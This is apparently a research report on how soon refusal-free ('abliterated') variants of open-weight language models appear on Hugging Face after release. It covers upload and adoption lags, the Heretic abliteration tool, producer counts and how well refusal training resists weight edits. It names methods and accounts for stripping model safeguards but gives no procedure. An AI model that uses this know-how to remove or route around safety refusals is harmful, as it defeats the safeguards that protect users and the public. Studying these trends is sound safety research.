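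The version with all the ingredients held up best and still refused most harmful requests after the edit. Versions trained only on filtered or rewritten text lost many more of their refusals. This fits the explanation that refusals taught in one narrow style are concentrated inside the model, where a single edit can affect them, while safety learned in several ways is more spread out.

Agnihotri and colleagues also call refusal-only training the most fragile kind, but their experiment doesn't quite test that. Of the six versions, every one with refusal dialogues also had filtered and rewritten text, and that combination resisted the edit fairly well. The closest thing to a refusal-only model is an ordinary chat model. Of the four ordinary models, Llama 3.3 lost the most refusals.

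The larger reasons not to extend the result to commercial releases are that the model was tiny, the test used 50 harmful requests, and the attackers made one attempt at fixed settings. People who make refusal-free variants adjust their settings until something works. Qwen3 lost none of its refusals in the experiment, but the Jinx group had published refusal-free versions of it by August 2025.

### Are newer models harder to strip?

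If developers had been making refusals steadily harder to remove, each new generation of models should resist removal better than the last. Weidmann, Heretic's author, has claimed something close to this, saying that in his experience simple edits usually work on older models but often fail on the latest ones. Young's comparison, published in November 2026, is the first independent test of the claim, and the answer in its full title is "not uniformly".

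Young tried to remove refusals from five pairs of models, each an older and a newer release from one developer. For every model, each method got the same number of attempts and the same limit on how far the model could drift from the original. An automatic judge then counted how many of 972 harmful requests each altered model still refused. Removal counted as harder if the newer model in a pair refused more.

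| Older and newer model | Before any edit | After simpler edits | After the heavier edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3.8-27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B, Gemma 4 31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo-2-32B, Olmo-3.1-32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral Small 2409, Mistral Small 3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

The figures are in percentage points, and a plus sign means the newer model refused more. Those for simpler edits are averages of three methods, or four for the small Qwen pair.

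Only in the two Qwen pairs was it harder to remove refusals from the newer model with both kinds of edit, and the newer Qwen models also refused more before editing. Refusals were much easier to remove from the newer Gemma model with the heavier edit. The newer Mistral Small model refused far more than the older one before editing, but lost that advantage completely afterward.

Many of these differences could be chance. When Young repeated the searches for the small Qwen pair with a different random starting point, the 14.2-point difference after the heavier edit vanished. Given that much variation, only OLMo's increase after simpler edits stands out whichever way Young models the noise. Gemma's 4.7-point rise depends on the choice of requests, since it comes entirely from 200 requests about malicious code that Young compiled. On the public test sets, the newer Gemma model refused less.

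The study also measures how many refusals remain after a fixed amount of effort, not how long removal takes. Makers of public variants put in more effort. One public variant of Qwen3.8-27B refused 1.4 per cent of the requests, while Young's best version refused 14.0 per cent. For Olmo-3.1-32B the figures were 0.7 and 10.8 per cent. These public variants differed more from the original models than Young's best versions did, but on average scored within a point of the originals on tests of ability. Young tested every model with reasoning switched off, so the figures may make variants of reasoning models look better than they are.

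### OLMo-2-32B: resistance or lack of interest?

Before publishing the altered models, Young checked for existing refusal-free derivatives and found public ones for nine of the ten originals. The exception was OLMo-2-32B, from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that releases its training data along with its models. OLMo-2-32B had been out since March 2025, but in November 2026 Young could find no third-party abliteration of it.

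Resistance to editing is a poor explanation for which models people strip of refusals. OLMo-2-32B refused 83.2 per cent of harmful requests before editing and 3.6 per cent after one of the simpler edits, the lowest figure that edit achieved on any of the ten models. Its successor, Olmo-3.1-32B, still refused 65.0 per cent after the same edit, yet it is the one of the two with a public variant.

Low demand is a better explanation, although nobody has measured it. Someone who wanted a refusal-free model of about this size could already use a variant of Qwen2.5-32B, which came out six months before OLMo-2-32B, and researchers who choose OLMo for its open training data may have little use for one. Young may also have missed an existing variant, because he looked for abliterations and not for models fine-tuned from the pretrained weights under unrelated names.

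Licensing doesn't explain the gap. OLMo-2-32B has a permissive licence, while Google's terms for Gemma 2 forbid attempts to circumvent safety filters. Young withheld his own Gemma 2 variants for that reason, but other people had published theirs anyway.

Young then released altered versions of OLMo-2-32B, the first refusal-free variants found for that model. They count as published because anyone with a Hugging Face account gets automatic approval to download them. The model's upload lag is therefore about 20 months, although removing its refusals takes only about an hour of computing. Llama 4 Scout and some of the very large models may have blanks for the same reason, but checking would take a search like Young's for each model.

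## When like is compared with like, has the lag shrunk?

For models of up to about 150 billion parameters, the upload lag has not measurably shrunk. Its median was one day for both 2023 and 2026 releases. The adoption lag appears to have fallen from 3.5 days in 2023 to one day in 2025, but those two figures come from only three models. The table groups the models by the year their developers published the weights.

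| Year of release | Releases in the series | Upload lags found (days) | Median | Range | Adoption lags found (days) | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1–1 | 2, 5 | 3.5 | 2–5 |
| 2024 | 4 | none | | | none | | |
| 2025 | 4 | 1, 4 | 2.5 | 1–4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2026 | 4 | 1, 1, 3 | 1 | 1–3 | none | | |

The median of two values is their midpoint, so the median upload lag for 2025 is (1 + 4) ÷ 2 = 2.5 and the median adoption lag for 2023 is (2 + 5) ÷ 2 = 3.5. The samples are tiny. There are two upload lags for 2023, none for 2024, two for 2025 and three for 2026. There are two adoption lags for 2023, one for 2025, and none for 2024 or 2026.

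The table excludes the seven models above 150 billion parameters because none has a dated refusal-free variant, so there is no median or range to compare. One of the models was released in 2024, two in 2025 and four in 2026.

For the smaller models, the missing dates have little effect on the comparison between 2023 and 2026. In 2023 only Mixtral's lag is unknown, and because the other two lags are both one day, the median is one day whatever Mixtral's lag was. In 2026 only Muse Glimmer's lag is unknown. If its first variant appeared on release day, the median is still one day, and if it took months, the median is (1 + 3) ÷ 2 = 2 days. Neither missing value could make the 2026 median shorter than the 2023 median. The 2025 median is much less certain because two of its four lags are unknown, and it could be anything from half a day to about eight weeks.

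The dated lags have error ranges too. The largest fall consistent with the dates is in the median lag from 2.5 days to zero. This assumes that every 2026 variant appeared on release day and every 2023 variant appeared on the latest date consistent with its records, which is three days after release for Llama 2 (if Luna doesn't count) and two for Mistral 7B. Under the opposite assumptions, the median rises slightly.

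### How far can a one-day lag fall?

The number of refusal-free variants has grown so much that it seems obvious the lag has collapsed. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* counted 42 new uncensored models in April 2023 and 872 in March 2025, about 21 times as many. 10a Labs found that producers made about 89 original variants a month from January 2024 to October 2025 and about 338 a month over the next four and a half months.

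But these upload counts can rise because more people are altering more models, even if the time to a famous model's first variant hasn't changed. Gemma 3 came out in March 2025, when 872 new models were uploaded, and its first known variant took four days, compared with one day for Llama 2. The 42 models uploaded in April 2023 show that people were already making such variants three months before Llama 2 came out.

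A median lag of one day can fall by at most one day. Even if Luna doesn't count and Llama 2's lag was the two days that Sung took, the lag could fall by at most two days. A fall from two days to the 90 minutes that Weidmann claimed for Gemma 4 would be a 97 per cent reduction, but only 46.5 hours.

Commey's model of release decisions gives a rough idea of how much those hours matter. He assumes, for illustration, that the defenders a developer selects for early access put a new model to use at a rate of 2.5 per year, which means after about five months on average. The chance that a defender has the model working within *t* years is then 1 − e^(−2.5*t*), or 1.4 per cent after two days and 19 per cent after 30 days. If these numbers are roughly right, defenders would lose very little if a two-day lag disappeared and a good deal more if a one-month lag did. However, nobody has measured the actual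 rate.

Dates recorded only to the day can't show whether the lag has fallen from many hours to a few. A variant uploaded two hours after a 23:00 release has a recorded lag of one day, while one uploaded 22 hours after a 01:00 release has a recorded lag of zero. Qwen3.8-27B is one of the few models with a known release hour, 15:00 UTC according to EnGenious, so a variant uploaded the next day appeared between 9 and 33 hours after release. No hour is known for Llama 2's first variant, so a real drop from 40 hours to 10 could leave both models with a recorded lag of one day.

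### The adoption lag had more room

Widely used variants took longer to appear in 2023, so the adoption lag had more room to fall. It was two days for Llama 2 and five for Mistral 7B. The five-day figure is based on Hartford uploading Dolphin 2.0 on 2 October. A second record supports that date, as TheBloke (2023), in *dolphin-2.0-mistral-7B-GGUF*, began uploading compressed copies of the model the same day.

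Mistral 7B's adoption lag could be from one to 14 days. Llama 2's was two days, so the median of the two 2023 lags is between 1.5 and 8 days. The only adoption lag for 2025 is gpt-oss's one day, so the median fell by between half a day and seven days. If Luna also passed 10,000 downloads, Llama 2's lag was one day and the median may not have fallen at all.

The latest lag is the shortest of the three, but that is weak evidence of a trend, because it would happen one time in three if the lags were in random order. Including one more model could also change the result. If mlabonne's Gemma 3 variants have passed 10,000 downloads, the 2025 median is 2.5 days, one day less than in 2023.

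The age of the models also distorts the comparison, because variants of older models have had longer to collect downloads. Suppose two models, released in August 2023 and August 2026, each get a rough variant on day 2 with 300 downloads a month and a better one on day 20 with 6,000 a month. By October 2026, the older model's rough variant has over 11,000 downloads, so that model's adoption lag is 2 days. The newer model's rough variant has 600 and its better one 12,000, so its adoption lag is 20 days, ten times as long despite the identical history.

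Real download figures are consistent with this effect. The Irish Times reported Weidmann's count of more than 3,500 models made with Heretic, with 13 million downloads in total. Those models were at most about six months old and averaged about 3,700 downloads each. The 11,598 models in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, many of them older, averaged 15,461. Age can't explain the whole difference, because Lin and colleagues also counted popular pretrained models, and a few models with millions of downloads raise their average.

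A small number of accounts also have a large influence on the adoption lag. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found that the top 5 per cent of accounts, about 65, received over 60 per cent of the downloads. 10a Labs found that Hartford's Dolphin family powered 30 per cent of the 1,643 applications in its survey. The lag may depend on when one of a few dozen people has time to uncensor a model, and one person's busy week could shift a yearly median based on only two models.

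### Famous releases and all the others

The series consists of well-known releases, which people are likely to alter first. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025) found that 1.26 per cent of models on the hub accounted for 80 per cent of fine-tuning, and 0.035 per cent for 80 per cent of downloads.

A study that tracks only famous models can miss most of the change in the lag. Suppose 100 models are released in a year, and refusal-free variants appear after one day for the 5 famous models and after 60 days for the other 95. If the lag for those 95 falls to 30 days the next year and the famous models still take one day, the study would show no change.

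OLMo-2-32B had no refusal-free variant for 20 months (roughly 600 days), until Young's variants appeared. Adding it to the 2025 releases with lags of 1 and 4 days raises the median lag from 2.5 to 4 days and the mean from 2.5 to about 200. The median is clearly the better summary here, but even it depends on whether a study looks for neglected models like this one.

If the lag has shrunk a great deal anywhere, it is probably among these less famous models, where it was once weeks or months long. 10a Labs describes one account that altered models from 72 families in 79 days, which hints at wider coverage. But nobody has published lags for a random sample of releases, so a large drop in their lag remains a guess.

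### Releases that have no variant yet

An observation is right-censored when the event of interest has not happened by the time observation ends. *Redditors in Recovery* (2019) studied when people who discuss drugs on Reddit first post in a recovery forum. It followed 2,367 users for up to 12 months, and only 165 posted in one. An average over those 165 would describe only the quickest 7 per cent, so the study used a survival model, which also accounts for the time the others went without posting.

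The same mistake can make the lag appear to shrink sharply. Suppose that in each of two years, four of ten releases get a variant after 2 days and six after 100 days. For the older year, all ten lags are known and the median is 100 days. For the newer year, a researcher who looks 30 days after the releases finds only the four early variants and reports a median of 2 days.

Most of the blanks in the series are for releases that have a refusal-free variant but no date for it. A survival model that treated these releases as still without a variant would exaggerate their lags. OLMo-2-32B, however, had no known variant until Young's release, so it was right-censored. The day before that release, its correct entry would have been "more than 20 months", which is informative even without an end date.

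### Fixed windows after release

A fixed window measures whether a refusal-free variant appeared within 30 days of release, rather than how long the first one took. Every release gets the same amount of time, and a release with no variant by day 30 counts as a no instead of being left out of the comparison.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Visibility and Technical Reuse*, used this method to study how Hugging Face models end up in Spaces, the site's public demo applications. They grouped models by release date and calculated the share used in a Space within 30, 90, 180 and 365 days. Models from earlier years were more likely to have been used in a Space within each window.

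They also grouped the delays by the year each Space was created, and the median delay grew over time because new applications kept using old models. The choice of year matters for refusal-free variants too. OLMo-2-32B's 20-month lag counts toward 2025 if a study groups lags by the model's release, and toward 2026 if it groups them by the variant's upload. Only grouping by release shows how long people waited for models of a given year.

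Thirty days seems a reasonable window. *Is Open Source the Future of AI?* (2025) found that people who build on a new model seem to make most of the useful improvements in about a month. That result concerns benchmark scores, not refusals, but it suggests that much of the early work on a model happens within 30 days.

Researchers must also leave out releases whose window is still open. *Forecasting Conceptual Diffusion in Science* (2026) studied how ideas in quantum computing spread over five years. Its data ended in 2023, so its main analysis covered 1996 to 2018, the years with a complete follow-up. For a 30-day window, the same rule would exclude any model released in the past 30 days.

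In the series, every dated upload lag is four days or less, so each dated release counts as a yes. The undated releases could be either:

| Year of release | Known to have a variant within 30 days | If every undated release also had one |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 2024 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 2025 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 2026 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

The share could have been 100 per cent in every year, so the window provides no evidence of a speed-up. If each variant's downloads were counted for only 60 days, both invented models above would have an adoption lag of 20 days.

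Fixed windows do not correct for deleted repositories. If every model got exactly one variant within 30 days, and one repository in ten was lost each year (an invented rate), a search would find variants for about 73 per cent of models after three years but 98 per cent after two months. The share would appear to rise by 25 points.

### A changing mix of sizes

None of the 2023 releases in the series is a very large model. Very large models make up one of five releases in 2024, two of six in 2025 and four of eight in 2026. Combining all sizes would therefore compare a year of smaller models with a year in which half the models were very large.

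The average lag can change simply because the mix of model sizes changes. Suppose that small models always take one day and very large ones always take 15. A year with ten small releases would have an average lag of one day, while a later year with five of each would average (5 × 1 + 5 × 15) ÷ 10 = 8 days, even though the lag for each size had stayed the same. If the very large models were left out because they have no dates, the later year would look as quick as the earlier one, even though half its releases were missing from the average.

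The lag may have shrunk more for very large models than for small ones, because altering large models requires rented hardware and so leaves more time to save. But there isn't enough evidence to tell. The 33-day upper limit on removing GLM-5.3's refusals doesn't establish when a refusal-free version was publicly uploaded, and there is no comparable figure for Llama 3.1 405B to use as a baseline.

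### Shrunk, or already short?

The adoption lag gives the best numerical support for the claim that the time has shrunk. Its median fell from 3.5 days to one, and it fell at least somewhat on most readings of the Mistral 7B records. It fell even though the bias from age tends to make newer models look slower.

The time needed to undo refusal training may have fallen a great deal since 2023. The yearly medians don't capture this because the 2023 variants with a known parent started from pretrained weights and so bypassed refusal training, whereas those of 2025 and 2026 had to undo it. But nobody can calculate the change without a dated 2023 variant that certainly came from a chat model.

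The upload lag suggests that the wait was already short in 2023. At least one refusal-free version of a famous small model was available the next day in 2023, and usually within a few days in 2025 and 2026. Deletions and inconsistent labels make the 2023 lags look longer than they were, so correcting for them could only strengthen this reading.

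## Did easier tools or a larger community shorten the lag?

Easier tools and a larger community probably didn't shorten the lag much for famous models, because people were already publishing refusal-free variants within a day or two in 2023. The only recorded fall is in the adoption lag, and its latest value comes from gpt-oss, which OpenAI released three months before the automated tool Heretic came into use. Both changes may have shortened the lag more for obscure models, where the wait was longer, but nobody has dated enough of those variants to tell.

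Both explanations are plausible. Heretic has made abliteration easier, and the number of accounts that make refusal-free variants has grown quickly. The 10a Labs survey has the fullest evidence on both.

### How 10a Labs counted

10a Labs searched Hugging Face for 43 terms that strongly suggest a variant and 12 that do so only in context, including Chinese and Japanese equivalents. It also collected every repository from 15 prolific accounts. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, then sorted the 17,727 candidates into five groups:

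| Group | Repositories |
|---|---|
| Original refusal-free variants | 3,471 |
| Compressed copies | 8,164 |
| Blends of several models | 547 |
| Datasets linked to the removal of safeguards | 178 |
| False positives | 5,367 |

The survey dates each repository by its publication on the hub.

Nobody checked GPT-5's labels by hand, and 10a Labs did not estimate how many were wrong. The closest evidence comes from *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, which tested a different language model on the descriptions of 2,436 models that the researchers had already labelled. That language model sorted 85 per cent of them correctly. GPT-5 is newer and had a different set of candidates, so its error rate could be quite different.

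GPT-5 labelled the models from every month, so its errors would matter little in comparisons between months if their rate stayed steady, but more if it changed. Makers who use Heretic often include "Heretic" in their variants' names, as two of the Gemma 4 makers did. Those variants are easier to find and classify than models with uninformative names, so part of any rise after the tool appeared could come from clearer names.

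### The jump in November 2025

10a Labs found no variants made with Heretic in October 2025. In November it found 132, or 55.5 per cent of that month's original variants.

| Measure | January 2024 to October 2025 | November 2025 to early March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Original variants per month | about 89 | about 338 |
| Producers found by the end of the period | about 640 | over 1,055 |
| New producers per month | about 29 | about 92 |

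The last row is calculated from the row above it. A running total of producers can only rise, so the monthly rate is a better sign of change, and it roughly tripled.

Heretic users also made more models each, 4.6 on average, compared with 2.1 for people who fine-tuned on data without refusals. Just under half of the Heretic users stopped after one model, compared with 69 to 75 per cent of those who used fine-tuning methods.

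Michigan Public reports that the number of abliterated models grew tenfold, to over 6,000 by the end of May 2026, which points to the same conclusion. The story, from NPR, also cites research by NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium in Nebraska, which found that abliterated models now outnumber those stripped of refusals by other methods.

The 6,000 must include many copies, since 10a Labs found only 3,471 originals made by any method up to March. Weidmann's figure of more than 3,500 models made with Heretic probably includes copies too. Based on the survey, there were roughly 800 Heretic originals by early March, which would make about 2,800 models in total at an average of 2.4 copies each. Weidmann's figure is from May, so it is compatible with this estimate.

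### Why more variants need not mean a shorter wait

The survey measures output, which can rise while the wait for a new model's first variant stays the same, because one producer can add dozens of variants of older models to the monthly total. The account that altered models from 72 families in 79 days used Heretic, and many of those families were probably not new.

The survey also starts too late to show what changed after 2023. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* does cover 2023, and it reports a 21-fold rise in monthly uploads up to March 2025, before Heretic existed. The number of variants could therefore grow greatly without that tool. The two series can't be joined, because one counts copies and some pretrained models while the other counts only deliberate originals. Lin and colleagues also found that makers had often automated the work with scripts shared on hosting sites, so automation did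 not begin with Heretic.

Variants made without Heretic also became more common. If the 132 Heretic variants in November 2025 were 55.5 per cent of that month's output, people made about 106 by other methods, which is more than the earlier monthly average of 89. Heretic's share was 54 per cent in the first quarter of 2026. If that share held for the whole period after October, other methods produced about 155 variants a month, roughly 75 per cent more than before. Heretic would then account for almost three quarters of the rise in the monthly average from 89 to 338.

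That split is rough. The 89 is an average over 22 months, and output in the last of those months may have been well above it. In the other direction, some of the variants counted here as "other methods" must be unlabelled Heretic models, because 21 per cent of the originals carry no sign of how their makers produced them and another 17 per cent show that the maker used abliteration but not which tool.

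Growth of the hub could explain some of the remainder. Earlier studies counted about 997,000 models on Hugging Face in August 2024 and 1.88 million a year later. *Racing to Release* (Liu, Kang and Yang, 2026) counted 2,556,240 on 3 February 2026. Between the two periods, the hub's monthly growth rose by some 60 per cent, from about 74,000 models to around 120,000. Refusal-free originals grew much faster, nearly quadrupling, but a busier hub would have raised their number somewhat even without Heretic.

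### A before-and-after test

A fair test would compare the lags of similar models from either side of November 2025. The models should be of similar size, and each should have a first variant that someone made from the finished chat model. That rules out Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, whose early variants mostly came from pretrained weights. Five releases in the series qualify:

| Model | Release | Heretic in use? | Upload lag | Does the first variant's name mention Heretic? |
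|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 12B and 27B | March 2025 | No | 4 days | No |
| gpt-oss-20b | August 2025 | No | 1 day | No |
| Gemma 4 31B | April 2026 | Yes | 3 days | No |
| Gemma 4 12B | June 2026 | Yes | 1 day | Yes |
| Qwen3.8-27B | August 2026 | Yes | 1 day | Unknown |

The average lag was 2.5 days before Heretic and about 1.7 days after it, a difference that could easily be chance. Four of the ten ways to choose two of the five lags as the "before" group give an average of at least 2.5 days. So if the tool had no effect, a gap at least this large would appear 40 per cent of the time.

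Gemma is the closest match because Google made both generations. For the larger size, the lag fell from four days to three, a difference smaller than the likely error in the dates. For the 12B size, it fell from four days to one, but producers had already been altering other Gemma 4 models for two months, and their experience could explain the drop just as well as the tool could.

The name of a model's first variant is another clue to whether Heretic shortened the lag. The earliest dated variant of Gemma 4 31B, from 5 April, does not have "heretic" in its name, while the 26B variant that followed on 7 April does. A maker can use Heretic without putting it in the name, so this is not proof. But if the maker of the 5 April variant did not use it, Gemma 4's recorded lag would have been three days even without the tool.

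The same comparison could set an upper limit on the time Heretic saved for any model. If the first Heretic variant appeared on day 1 and the first made by another method on day 4, Heretic saved at most three days. For Gemma 4 12B, only the date of the first Heretic variant is known.

Weidmann's unconfirmed figure of 90 minutes for Gemma 4 can't show whether the lag has shortened, because no maker has given a comparable time for a release before November 2025.

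A stronger test would also need a comparison group of models that Heretic couldn't process when they came out. As a made-up example, suppose the median lag fell from 6 days to 2 for models the tool supported and from 9 to 7 for models it didn't. Other changes would then explain roughly two days of the four-day fall among supported models, and Heretic would explain the other two. Nobody has collected dates for such a group.

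### What more producers can do

A larger community should shorten the lag because the lag depends on the fastest producer, and the fastest of 40 people is usually quicker than the fastest of 20. Suppose *n* people work on a new model independently, and the time each one needs follows an exponential distribution with an average of *m* days. The expected wait for the first to finish is then *m* ÷ *n*. If each person needs 40 days on average, the expected wait is 2 days with 20 people and 1 day with 40.

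By this formula, growth from 640 to 1,055 producers would cut a two-day lag to about 1.2 days. But if twice as many models came out and the producers spread themselves evenly over them, each model would have fewer producers than before, and the lag would rise to about 2.4 days. More producers shorten the lag only if their number grows faster than the number of models they want to alter.

The even spread is the least realistic assumption here. Most producers have little effect on how soon a particular release gets its first variant, since 61 per cent of them published only one, while 22 accounts made 31 per cent of all originals. The account behind the first gpt-oss variant, huihui-ai, is one of the most prolific. For a famous release, the relevant *n* is probably the few dozen regulars who watch for new models, and a thousand occasional contributors may add almost nothing to it.

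Producers also concentrate on a few model families. Based on the survey's shares, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models account for nearly four fifths of everything 10a Labs found. A new Qwen or Gemma model therefore gets far more attention than one from a less popular developer.

### A crowd that moves on

Research on Hugging Face communities helps explain why attention is so uneven. Choksi, Mandel and Benthall (2025), in *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models*, collected the records of 1,122,334 models from May 2022 to December 2024, along with every comment and proposed change. Only 8.5 per cent of the models had any discussion.

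Choksi and colleagues found that when people discussed a model, activity lasted 43 days on average and involved about two participants. Among models with at least 100 days of activity, comments and contributors peaked at the start and settled at a low level about 50 days after the first comment. Models with larger communities tended to lose contributors more steeply.

Choksi and colleagues found that users of a software framework for Apple computers stayed on Hugging Face and moved from one new model to the next. They found similar patterns among models tagged for role-playing and among those tagged "Not-For-All-Audiences". Hugging Face uses the second tag for content it considers unsuitable for some users, and *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found it on about one in six uncensored models. Choksi and colleagues did not study producers of refusal-free variants separately, but these two tags are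 the closest match in their data.

If producers behave in the same way, a famous release attracts many of them on the first day, whatever the size of the hub. This fits a lag that was already a day in 2023. It also suggests that a model with no refusal-free variant in its first weeks may go a very long time without one, because by then producers have moved on to newer models.

The growing number of models increased competition for attention. Between the first three months of the data and the last three, comments rose 8.7-fold and new models 15-fold, so there were about 40 per cent fewer comments for each new model. (Choksi and colleagues also report that comments per model stayed at around 2.6 to 2.75, presumably counting only models that had some.) These figures show that a community can grow a great deal and still have less time for each release, but they don't show how many more chat models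 the producers had to choose from, because the new models include derivatives and models of every type.

### Does it pay to be early?

Producers have a reason to hurry if early variants get more recognition. Liu, Kang and Yang tested this for derivatives in general, using likes to measure recognition. They took the 100 most-downloaded models released in each month of 2024 and collected derivatives published within 365 days of their parents. Removing likely spam left 66,935 derivatives of 805 models.

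The analysis is a regression, which estimates how likes vary with one factor while holding the others constant. The factors were the days between the parent's release and the derivative's, the number of rival derivatives of the same parent that week, and the downloads of both models. Later derivatives received fewer likes, and so did those published in weeks with more rivals. The first pattern appeared in 11 of the 12 monthly groups, and the second in 10.

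The reported coefficients suggest that publishing slightly sooner brings very little reward. A derivative that appears a day later gets about 0.1 per cent fewer likes, and one that appears 30 days later gets about 3 per cent fewer. Doubling the number of rivals in the same week reduces likes by about 4.5 per cent.

But the figures could overstate or understate the advantage of being early. Hugging Face shows only the running total of likes, so a derivative from the first week had almost a year longer to collect them than one from the last week of the window. That exaggerates the advantage. The analysis holds a derivative's own downloads constant, though, which hides part of the advantage because downloads are one of the main things an early derivative gains. A straight line fitted over a whole year could also miss a large reward confined to the first few days, the period that matters here.

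Most of these derivatives were not refusal-free variants, so the result may not carry over. A fine-tune for medical questions can differ from its rivals in many ways, but two abliterations of the same model do much the same thing, so the second may have little to offer unless it is better made. That would give makers of refusal-free variants a stronger reason to be first, though nobody has measured this.

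Racing could also harm quality. Liu and colleagues borrowed their framework from Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein's research on structural biology, which found that scientists completed the most promising projects faster but less well because they faced more competition. The hurried gpt-oss variant that users complained about fits that pattern. Liu and colleagues can't confirm that racing harmed quality, because likes measure popularity and they didn't test the models.

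### What redistributors change

Redistributors can't shorten the upload lag, because they have nothing to copy until a producer has published. They can shorten the adoption lag by making an early variant easy to run, so that it reaches 10,000 downloads when it otherwise wouldn't have. More copying can also have the opposite effect, because a variant qualifies only if its own page or a single copy passes the threshold. Suppose a rough variant A appears on day 1 and a better variant B on day 12:

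| What happens to variant A | A's most-downloaded page | B's most-downloaded page | Upload lag | Adoption lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody copies it | 2,000 | 30,000 | 1 day | 12 days |
| One redistributor copies it, and the copy gets 15,000 downloads | 15,000 | 30,000 | 1 day | 1 day |
| Ten redistributors copy it and split those 15,000 downloads evenly | 2,000 | 30,000 | 1 day | 12 days |

In practice copying is concentrated, which favours the middle row. Three accounts made 52 per cent of the 8,164 compressed copies in the 10a Labs survey. The largest made 36 per cent by itself with a partly automated process, and it takes requests from the public in a forum with about 3,000 discussions. Another of the three describes itself as part of the same team, so one group made about 40 per cent of all the copies. (The third is Triangle104, the account that has since disappeared.)

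10a Labs found that some redistributors copy variants when users request them rather than following the producers' release schedules. A variant of a popular model is likely to be requested within hours, while a variant of an obscure one may never be copied. A producer's reputation also seems to increase copying. Variants from huihui-ai averaged more than nine copies each from other accounts, compared with about two for everyone else's.

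Downloads are similarly concentrated. According to the abstract of *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, "the top 20", presumably the top 20 per cent of accounts, received nearly 86 per cent of them. If the well-known accounts are busy, the adoption lag could be long even if a less-known account uploads a good variant immediately.

None of this explains why the adoption lag was shorter for gpt-oss than for the 2023 models. TheBloke began copying Sung's Llama 2 variant the day after it appeared, and Dolphin 2.0 the day it appeared. The known copy of the gpt-oss variant came a day after the original. Redistributors copied variants of famous models as quickly in 2023 as in 2025, so any gain from faster copying would have to be among less famous models.

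Demand for the finished variants was already growing before Heretic. 10a Labs counted about 30 new GitHub projects a month that used uncensored models in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. The rise sped up in mid-2025, which 10a Labs links to the growth of Ollama's library of ready-to-run models. This argument from timing is as weak as the one for Heretic, but it makes it harder to credit Heretic with making variants popular sooner.

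### Tools, people and new models

The effects of easier tools and a larger community are hard to separate because each contributes to the other. Heretic attracted producers who might never have learned the older methods, and a growing community gave its author a reason to build it and people to use it. If the lag did fall after November 2025, Heretic might have caused some of the fall by attracting more producers.

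The adoption lag fell before Heretic appeared, so Heretic can't explain the fall. A larger community could have contributed, since the number of producers and redistributors grew throughout 2024 and 2025, but the evidence for the fall comes from only three models.

Kawin Ethayarajh, who teaches applied AI at the University of Chicago, told the Financial Times that stripping a model's guardrails used to take a better-informed and more persistent person and is now much easier for the average one, according to Futurism's *New Tools Strip AI Guardrails In Minutes*. That is a change in who can do it, but the upload lag of a famous model depends on the quickest specialist, who could already do it.

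An easy tool such as Heretic should matter most for models that specialists don't have time to modify. The survey offers some support, because Heretic users returned to make more variants and one user covered 72 model families. If this account is right, the lag has fallen mainly for moderately popular releases, which used to wait weeks or months, and growth in the number of such releases has offset some of the gain. Easier tools seem a more likely cause of any fall there than a larger community, since more people following the same famous releases would still leave the others waiting.

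Ease alone isn't enough, however, since OLMo-2-32B went through the whole of Heretic's first year without a known refusal-free variant.
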